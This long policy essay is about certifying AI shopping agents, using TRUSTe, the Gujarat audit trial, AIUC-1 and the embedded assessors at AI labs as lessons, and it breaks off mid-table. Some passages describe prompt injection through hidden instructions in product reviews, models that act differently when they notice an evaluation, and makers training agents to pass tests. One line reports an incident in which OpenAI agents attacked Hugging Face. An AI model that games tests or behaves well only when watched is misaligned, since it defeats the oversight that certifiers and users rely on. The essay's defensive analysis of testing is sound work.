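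## TRUSTe and the Gujarat audits: independent certifiers paid by those they check

An independent certifier has no product of its own to protect. But if the makers of the agents it tests pay its fees, it has the same reason to be lenient as the security assessors in Australia. Two cases from outside AI show how much damage this can do. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to the websites it checked, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid the private auditors who measured their pollution.

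### Websites with a seal were less trustworthy

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit organisation. Websites could display its seal if they met its requirements, for example on disclosing how they used personal data. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than others. He compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine, with SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's software visits each site, enters a new email address into every form it finds, and counts the messages that arrive. It also installs the programs a site offers on a virtual computer and scans them for spyware.

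| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Maxmoolah, a TRUSTe member, promised "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week.

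Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to apply. A famous shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, whereas a dubious site can gain a lot. If the certifier checks carelessly, the dubious site gets the seal as easily as the shop does. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

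which means that trustworthy sites must be more likely to hold a seal than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

If users had learned to ignore the seal, sites would have stopped buying it. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so dubious sites later profited from the good name that respectable early members had given the seal. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

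TRUSTe rarely acted against its members. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints from users, and according to its own published reports, none led it to require a change from any member. Edelman points out that a certifier earns a fee only when it grants a certificate.

In a reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to get a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said that it had publicly expelled one offender, Gratis Internet, and that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The objection to SiteAdvisor is partly right. SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules for websites limited neither the number of emails nor the software a site could offer. Some sites with bad ratings may therefore have met TRUSTe's standard. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

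But visitors probably thought the seal meant a site was safe in general, much as someone might trust Carnahan and Phelps' coffee pot because its cord had passed a test.

BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, which was close to TRUSTe's top fee of $7,999. Its members still did slightly better than other sites, although the difference was not statistically significant. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and have a satisfactory record there. A certifier paid by its clients can therefore be reasonably strict. But BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

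### Yearly reviews that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified its members every year, with a review meant to pick up changes in a member's privacy policy, ownership or business model. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), alleges that TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in July 2008 but continued to certify sites whose privacy policies called it a non-profit.

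TRUSTe (2014) said it had missed less than 10% of the reviews due in that period, all for clients with multi-year agreements. Because these clients were already committed, reviewing them probably cost TRUSTe money without bringing in new fees.

TRUSTe agreed in November 2014 to settle the case for $200,000. That is less than $200 for each missed review, and a review that includes interviews and manual tests may well cost more. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March, forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process and requires it to keep detailed records of its programme for children's websites for ten years. The FTC's charge was deception, so it depended on TRUSTe having promised yearly reviews. A certifier that promised less could have done equally little without breaking a promise.

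TRUSTe ran the children's programme with the FTC's approval, and websites could use it to show that they complied with the federal law on children's privacy. In April 2017 TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle a case brought by New York's attorney general. The attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan "most or all" of the children's pages of 32 customers for outside tracking software, according to Hunton (2017), a law firm. IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program* reports that the case began when the attorney general investigated Roblox and Hasbro, two former users of the programme, and found trackers on their sites. The FTC's approval had not ensured that TRUSTe did its job, and the alleged failure came to light because the attorney general checked the same websites again.

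### A trial with 473 factories

In a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used such repeat checks on a large scale (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

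Each audited plant in Gujarat chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system.

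| | Ordinary system (240 plants) | Changed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant hires one | The researchers assign one at random |
| Pay | The plant pays a negotiated price | A common pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None during most of the trial | Engineering colleges remeasure a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings match the repeat checks |

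Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell there. If the plants had been aiming to stay just within the limit, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too.

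Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The changed system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the plants in the changed system, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest firms. Some false reporting probably remained, since auditors under the changed system still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

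Plants under the changed system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the ordinary system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings.

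The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator ordered or threatened to shut down a plant in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed plants' behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them.

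The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor can take the higher pay and still invent readings. If plants still choose their auditors, repeat checks are a weak remedy because lenient auditors still get more work. Reported pollution under the changed system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. But every auditor in that system started on the bonus scheme at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

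Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought $7,300 in benefits. Their measurements cover only two years, and they warn that auditors might eventually make deals with the people who repeat the measurements.

Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies with which they have financial or professional ties (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But the rules leave payment to later government guidelines. That could be a serious gap, because random assignment does little good if the fee is too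 low to cover a real audit.

### When honesty pays

Some certifiers stay honest even though their clients pay them, because a reputation for honesty brings in future fees. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out when this incentive is enough to prevent capture, where a certifier serves those it is meant to check.

In Strausz's model, the maker of a bad product can bribe the certifier for a good certificate. Buyers discover the product's real quality once they use it, and then never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest if

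G ≤ π × δ / (1 − δ).

Here G is the most the certifier can gain from one false certificate, π is its expected profit per year from honest work, and δ is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to it today. The right-hand side is the total future profit it would lose, valued in today's dollars.

Suppose a certifier of shopping agents makes a profit of $1 million a year and values next year's dollar at 90 cents. Its future profits are worth $9 million. If the maker of an unsafe agent offers $2 million for a certificate, the certifier is better off refusing.

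Now suppose five certifiers share the same market equally. Each makes $200,000 a year, so its future profits are worth $1.8 million, and the bribe is worth taking. Strausz therefore concludes that honest certification tends towards a monopoly. The audit market in Gujarat fits this reasoning, because competition among dozens of firms drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work. But the model leaves out some drawbacks of having a single certifier for agents. The certifier would have little reason to work quickly, and a maker it wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply.

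Strausz also finds that, to stay honest, a certifier may have to charge a higher fee than an ordinary monopolist would. A higher fee raises the profit on each certificate. It also leads more makers of fairly good products to go without certification, so buyers think better of uncertified products and pay more for them. The maker of a bad product then has less to gain from a false certificate and offers a smaller bribe.

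The model assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate. If they discovered only one in ten, the single certifier in the example would face an expected loss of $900,000 against a gain of $2 million. Repeat checks that raised the chance of discovery to one in four would increase the expected loss to $2.25 million and make honesty more profitable again.

This helps to explain why reputation failed to discipline TRUSTe. Few people who got spam or spyware could trace it to a site with a TRUSTe seal, and fewer would have blamed TRUSTe. When TRUSTe settled with the FTC, it still advertised that thousands of companies relied on it. By contrast, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the public learned it had approved false accounts at the energy company Enron.

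### Checking an agent again

Certifiers of agents would face almost the same conflict of interest over fees. If agent makers can choose their certifier, they will tend to prefer a quick and lenient one, and a certifier with one very large client will find it hard to fail that client. A US draft law on agents tries to limit such dependence with a cap on certifiers' revenue. If platforms paid instead, the bias would be reversed, since a certifier paid by Amazon would have a reason to fail Amazon's competitors. Paying certifiers from a common pool, as in Gujarat, avoids both problems, but the pool still needs a source of funding.

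Adverse selection should matter less if every agent needs a certificate to use platforms, since good and bad makers would all have to apply. But a certificate that gives access to every shop and bank is worth far more than a website seal, so there would be more to gain from a false one. Platforms may notice abuse sooner than ordinary web users did, and they could stop trusting a careless certifier. If the law obliged them to accept its certificates, they could no longer punish it this way, and a public supervisor would have to do so instead.

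Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI agents. In Gujarat, the colleges typically measured the same chimney or outlet ten days after the auditor, using the same method. Ten days after an agent's test, its maker may have installed a new model under the same name, or the shop may have redesigned its pages. Even an unchanged agent can respond differently to the same instruction. A second tester may therefore get a different result even if the first reported honestly.

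One answer is to preserve the agent version the certifier tested, along with its settings and the mock websites. A second tester could then run the same tests many times and compare how often the agent fails. This would check the certifier's honesty, but establishing that the version now on sale is safe would require separate tests of the live agent.

Live tests of what an agent does on a website should be cheaper than pollution measurements, because a tester can open an ordinary account and ask the agent to reorder coffee hundreds of times without visiting anyone. The maker shouldn't be able to recognise the tester, because it could use safer settings for an account it knew belonged to a certifier. Plants in Gujarat similarly knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters just for that day. Live tests reveal little about what happens on the maker's own servers, so the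 certifier also needs the maker's cooperation or a legal right to inspect.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified testers. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms working in its first year, all measuring the same pollutants by standard methods. Testing whether an agent obeys hidden instructions is a newer skill, and a tester may need weeks to understand how a particular agent works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they must first learn a client's systems. Longer assignments would suit agents, but they would also give the tester and the maker more time to become friendly.

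## AIUC-1 and embedded assessors: independent checks of AI systems today

Companies that make AI agents can already buy independent certificates for them, such as AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside researchers work on their premises and examine how they train and monitor the models that many agents run on. These embedded assessors study the model's developer, whereas an AIUC-1 audit examines a finished product.

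### What an AIUC-1 auditor tests

AIUC-1 has requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to Sensiba, a firm with provisional approval to do the audits, the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make it misbehave. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body audits the maker's policies, processes and operational controls.

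Certification takes 4 to 10 weeks and lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, whose customer-service agent is certified. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds that an outside tester must repeat the tests at least every three months. AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026, for example, it added controls for agents that speak, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Certification is faster than Australia's accreditation of firms that receive bank data, and it covers the agent's behaviour, which Google's laboratory checks of apps mostly leave out.

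AIUC-1 mainly serves businesses that buy agents. CompliancePoint recommends it for agents that deal with a company's customers, see confidential data or handle critical work. These businesses choose the agent and can negotiate with its maker. A shop visited by someone else's shopping agent hasn't chosen the agent or negotiated with its maker, so it also needs to know how the agent behaves toward it, for example how often it retries a failed request.

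### AIUC writes the standard and approves the auditors

A separate accreditation body normally approves auditors for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but AIUC approves the auditors for its own standard. If AIUC tolerated a lenient auditor, no outside accreditor would be responsible for stepping in. Sensiba also describes auditors helping clients identify gaps and draw up a roadmap at the start. This helps the client, but an auditor who has advised a company on its controls may be reluctant to fail them later.

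The link with insurance could make AIUC stricter than TRUSTe, which had no insurance claim to pay when a site with its seal sent spam. Suppose AIUC earns $20,000 from a certificate and insures the agent against a loss of $1 million. If a careless test raises the chance of that loss from 1% to 6%, it costs AIUC $50,000 on average, which is more than AIUC earns from the certificate. But if another insurer bears nine-tenths of the loss, the careless test costs AIUC only $5,000 on average, and AIUC still makes a profit. A platform that relies on AIUC-1 should ask what AIUC earns from each certificate and how much of a loss it would bear itself. Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to look for harm that never leads to a claim, such as an agent quietly copying a customer's old orders.

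Mindgard reports that AIUC raised $15 million in its first funding round and that a founder of Anthropic was among the investors. A small stake is unlikely to affect the audit of a particular agent. But AIUC-1 could cover agents built on Anthropic's models or its competitors' models, so AIUC should at least disclose such interests to the people who rely on its certificates.

### Researchers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

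Embedded assessors became a public issue after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. In September, Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic gave this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed with four agreements on 16 November.

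| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can't veto reports but can redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
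| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal tests | One report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses; OpenAI can request redactions |
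| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The details on Anthropic come partly from a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The details on OpenAI come from its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors' announcements, and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

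OpenAI's assessors have less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If another employee approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules may well make employees hesitate to report problems.

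Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. By contrast, Anthropic let its model Claude read internal Slack channels, documents and code when it asked Claude to review a risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

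The agreements give the assessors some protection. Transluce accepts no payment for its work, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce can report the refusal and explain how it affected the conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee. A certifier of shopping agents would benefit from similar rights, preferably with a public authority rather than a committee connected to the company.

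Goodfire is less independent, since its work is meant mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may make the models safer, but a platform deciding whether to trust an agent would need an assessment from someone whose main job isn't to help the agent's maker.

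OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for a security flaw, because thieves could use the published details against customers. But the delay needs a firm limit, or the maker could hold back an embarrassing report indefinitely.

### What the public versions left out

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an assessor can learn from evidence the public doesn't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They called the report "far from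 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

They based this judgement on Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples that the public version omitted. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert who saw only the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring, even if she had reasoned well.

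This review took place under older terms. The reviewers didn't have employee-like access, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

A later assessment went much deeper, but the public saw less of the evidence. On 5 November METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's public risk report had called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low,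 but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it contained details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts might have disagreed with METR if they had seen it, and the redactions were enough to prevent that discussion without a veto.

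One partial remedy is to have the assessor judge the redactions as well. METR did this in March, when it saw an unredacted report and checked five proposed redactions and Anthropic's labels for them (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)). Redaction should also be less of a problem for shopping agents, because a company may have good reason to hide how it trains a model but not how often its agent overspent in a mock shop.

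Access to a company's documents is most useful to an assessor who also has her own evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that the report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. A certifier of agents should also run its own tests instead of only checking the maker's.

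Embedded assessments take a lot of skilled work. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years. Checking 500 agents in the same depth would take 1,000 person-years. Embedded assessments make more sense for the few companies whose models run many agents, with each agent put through a shorter test like AIUC-1's.

Assessors also have to protect what they learn. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A certifier that held the code of hundreds of agents and records of their security flaws would be a much more attractive target.

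### How many trials a tester needs

Suppose a tester asks the shopping agent to reorder coffee 300 times, and it stays within the $20 limit every time. This doesn't prove that the agent never overspends. If it fails with probability p on each order, and the orders are independent, the chance of n orders without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The tester wants to rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record very unlikely, say less than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

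p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about 4.9% of the time. If the agent fails once in the 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

A 1% limit on the failure rate would be far too loose for an agent that spends money. To get the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, the trials would take 1,000 hours if run one after another, or ten hours on 100 mock shops at once. This is manageable if a computer can score them. But even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that places a million orders a day would get 100 wrong daily.

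The formula also works only if the test orders resemble real ones. If the tester repeats the same coffee order 30,000 times, she learns very little about what the agent does when the usual brand is sold out or the only packet left comes with a subscription. She has to vary the products, prices, page layouts and instructions. She also has to report separate results for the situations that matter most, because an agent with an overall failure rate of 0.01% could fail much more often on subscriptions.

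### Attacks, updates and models that notice a test

Resistance to prompt injection is harder to measure because attackers don't act at random. Suppose an agent resists 3,000 hidden instructions in a test. By the same formula, its failure rate for instructions of that kind is below 0.1%. But if the rate is close to 0.1% and an attacker tries 1,000 independent variations, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. The attacker can put the successful one in a product review, where it may fool the agent of every customer who looks at the product. Attackers can also invent a type of attack that wasn't in the test.

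A standard should therefore also require limits that hold when the agent has been fooled. If the customer's payment token is capped at $20, a hidden instruction can't make the agent spend $500. A tester can check such a cap far more conclusively than whether a model will always ignore bad advice. The cap wouldn't stop the agent from revealing the customer's address, so the agent also needs strict limits on what data it can read and where it can send it.

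An agent's test results can become outdated when its maker updates the underlying model. METR published its evaluations of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 9 June and 22 September 2026, 15 weeks apart. An agent whose maker switched from the first to the second could have run on a different model at each of AIUC-1's quarterly tests. For much of the time between tests, customers could have been using a version of the agent that no outside tester had examined. Makers could reduce this risk by running a fixed set of automated tests before every change of model and sending the results to the certifier. A full reassessment would then be needed only if the results got worse or the agent gained new powers, such as making payments.

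Fixed tests can also become too easy. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which did so well that METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities with those tasks alone. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as intended, reflect good behaviour or training to do well on the benchmarks. She adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Checking whether a shopping agent stays within $20 is much simpler, but its maker could still train it to pass a published test, so a certifier should publish the requirements and keep some of the test cases secret.

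Secrecy doesn't help if the model can recognise that it is in a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated or overseen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. An agent might notice that a mock shop has no real customers, or that an unusual number of products carry hidden instructions. If it then behaved unusually well, even 30,000 clean trials would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real shop.

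Testers can make the mock shop more realistic, use ordinary accounts on real shops, and study what the agent has done for real customers. AIUC-1 auditors already review logs, and Transluce will read the raw reasoning that OpenAI's models produce, along with transcripts from earlier training and tests. For a shopping agent, the most useful records would be refunds, complaints and cancelled orders. The agent's maker and the shop each hold some of these records, and the published results would have to leave out customers' personal details.

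### Licensed verifiers and common standards in the US

These arrangements are mostly voluntary in the US. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the companies can still largely choose the evaluator and the terms.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have gone further by having the state license private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not become law that year. Supporters of the idea now often call such bodies independent verification organisations. Legal protection would encourage developers to apply, but it would also make a false certificate more valuable and could make it harder for injured customers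 to get compensation. The state would have to inspect the certifiers' work and withdraw licences from careless ones.

A licence would also be of limited use without a good standard to test against. NIST's general framework for managing AI risks offers guidance but no certificate. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, including work on their security and identity. A common method for measuring resistance to prompt injection would be especially useful, because platforms could compare results from different certifiers, and a maker couldn't get a better score by choosing the certifier with the easiest test.

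## The Certified Delegation model: a certificate that limits refusal

A certificate that stops a platform from refusing an agent also affects how much the agent's maker is willing to invest in it. In July 2026, Zhang and Xu built an economic model of this effect that compares three rules. Under platform control, the platform may refuse any agent. Under user control, it must accept any agent the user sends. Under Certified Delegation, it must accept an agent that meets a safety standard and may refuse the rest.

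### Why fear of exclusion discourages investment

Suppose the maker of the shopping agent could spend a year adapting it to one large shop's subscriptions, delivery options and returns. Little of this work would be useful elsewhere. Once the maker has done the work, the shop can threaten to block the agent unless the maker hands over most of the profit. A maker that expects this will invest less in adapting the agent, a problem economists call hold-up.

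Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains hold-up using the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract can't list every possible impurity in the coal. Ten years later ash turns out to matter, and the mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby. A plant owner who foresees this may build halfway between several mines, even though transport will cost more. The plant could buy the mine instead, but then the mine's manager would have less reason to develop new ideas, because the new owner could take part of the gain.

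Hart calls the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control." Giving this power to one side encourages that side to invest and discourages the other side from investing. For AI agents, the open question is whether a customer may use her account through software, and at present the platform usually decides.

The real-world evidence on platforms is indirect and mixed. *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) found that Android developers who faced a growing threat of a competing app from Google innovated less on the affected apps and raised those apps' prices, though they shifted some of their effort elsewhere. But *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, a study of 6,620 apps, found that after Google entered the photo app market in 2015, major updates became 9.6% more likely for affected apps than for similar unaffected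 ones. Neither study looks at a platform that shuts developers out. That threat is more serious because an app can survive next to a competitor but not without access.

### How the three parties share the value

In Zhang and Xu's model, a user, an agent's maker and a platform each invest before they negotiate. The user spends time setting up and supervising the agent. The maker improves the agent, and the platform spends on logins, fraud prevention and server capacity. If u, a and p stand for these three investments, the value they create together is

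V = 10 × u^0.2 × a^0.3 × p^0.25.

Doubling the maker's investment therefore raises the value by about 23%. It also quadruples the maker's cost, which is 0.6 × a². The units are arbitrary.

Agents can also harm the platform and other people, for example through fraud, leaked data or overloaded servers. The expected cost of this harm, which Zhang and Xu call risk, falls as the maker invests more:

K(a) = ρ0 / (1 + ρ1 × a).

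Here ρ0 is the risk if the maker invests nothing, and ρ1 measures how quickly investment reduces it.

The three parties then divide the value according to a formula called the Shapley value. Each party's share is the value it adds when it joins the deal, averaged over the six orders in which the parties could join one at a time.

Platform control and user control differ only in what the user and the maker could produce without the platform's cooperation. Under platform control they produce nothing, because the platform blocks the agent. Under user control the agent can still work, for example through the user's browser, and produces a smaller value of 2.5 × u^0.2 × a^0.3. In one of the six orders in which the three parties can join, the maker joins right after the user and before the platform, so it receives one-sixth of that smaller value. This gives the maker a reason to invest more.

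Under user control, the maker pays the full cost of making its agent safer but receives only a third of the benefit, so it does too little to prevent harm.

### The switching rule

Certified Delegation switches between the two rules depending on the agent's risk. A public authority or certifier announces a threshold, K̄:

- If K(a) ≤ K̄, the platform may not refuse the agent merely because it is automated.
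- If K(a) > K̄, the platform keeps its full right of refusal.

In the main example, ρ0 is 0.15, ρ1 is 2 and the threshold is 0.0305. The maker must therefore invest at least

a = (0.15 / 0.0305 − 1) / 2 ≈ 1.96.

A maker that invests 1.9 gets no protection, and one that invests 3 gets no more protection than one that invests 1.96. A certified agent can still lose its protection if it exceeds the user's authorisation, ignores her withdrawal of it or breaks rate limits.

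Venture capital contracts already shift control in a similar way. Hart describes research on start-ups whose investors gain control of the board if earnings fall below an agreed level, and whose founders keep more control if the company does well. But earnings are much easier to verify than an agent's risk, because an accountant can calculate them from the company's records.

### What the simulation finds

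Zhang and Xu calculate how much each party would invest under each rule and the resulting welfare, which is total value minus expected harm and the three parties' investment costs. The ideal column shows what a planner could achieve by choosing all three investments.

| | Ideal | Platform control | User control | Certified Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's investment | 1.89 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
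| Welfare | 10.90 | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 |
| Welfare lost compared with the ideal | – | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

Taking away the platform's veto by itself raises the maker's investment only from 1.01 to 1.08. Certified Delegation raises it to 1.96, because the maker has to invest that much to get the protection.

Certified Delegation beats both other rules only for thresholds between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of the range that Zhang and Xu tested. Above 0.047, the maker would qualify without any extra effort, so the result is the same as under user control. Below 0.022, meeting the standard costs more than it is worth. The range is wider when expressed as required investment, from about 1.1 to 2.9. But a real regulator would have no formula linking risk to investment and could easily set a threshold outside this range.

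Very little of the gain comes from safety. Moving from platform control to Certified Delegation raises welfare by 1.08, and only about 0.02 of that comes from lower expected harm. Zhang and Xu find the same pattern when they adapt the model to online shopping and assume a market worth $50 billion a year. Better agents contribute $3.73 billion to the gain and lower risk $0.05 billion. The model is therefore mainly an argument for encouraging investment, and it gives a platform that worries about fraud little reason to welcome certification.

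The main example also leaves out the cost of certification. The equations produce a welfare of 9.86 only if fees, audits and appeals cost nothing. If they cost more than 0.87, user control would be the better rule.

### Mismatches in the published table

Several figures in Zhang and Xu's results table don't follow from their formulas. The clearest case is risk under Certified Delegation, which the table gives as 0.020. At an investment of 1.96, the formula gives 0.15 / 4.92, or about 0.0305, which equals the threshold. A risk of 0.020 would require an investment of 3.25.

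Solving all the equations again with the stated parameters gives the figures after each slash below.

| Published / recomputed | Ideal | Platform control | User control | Certified Delegation |
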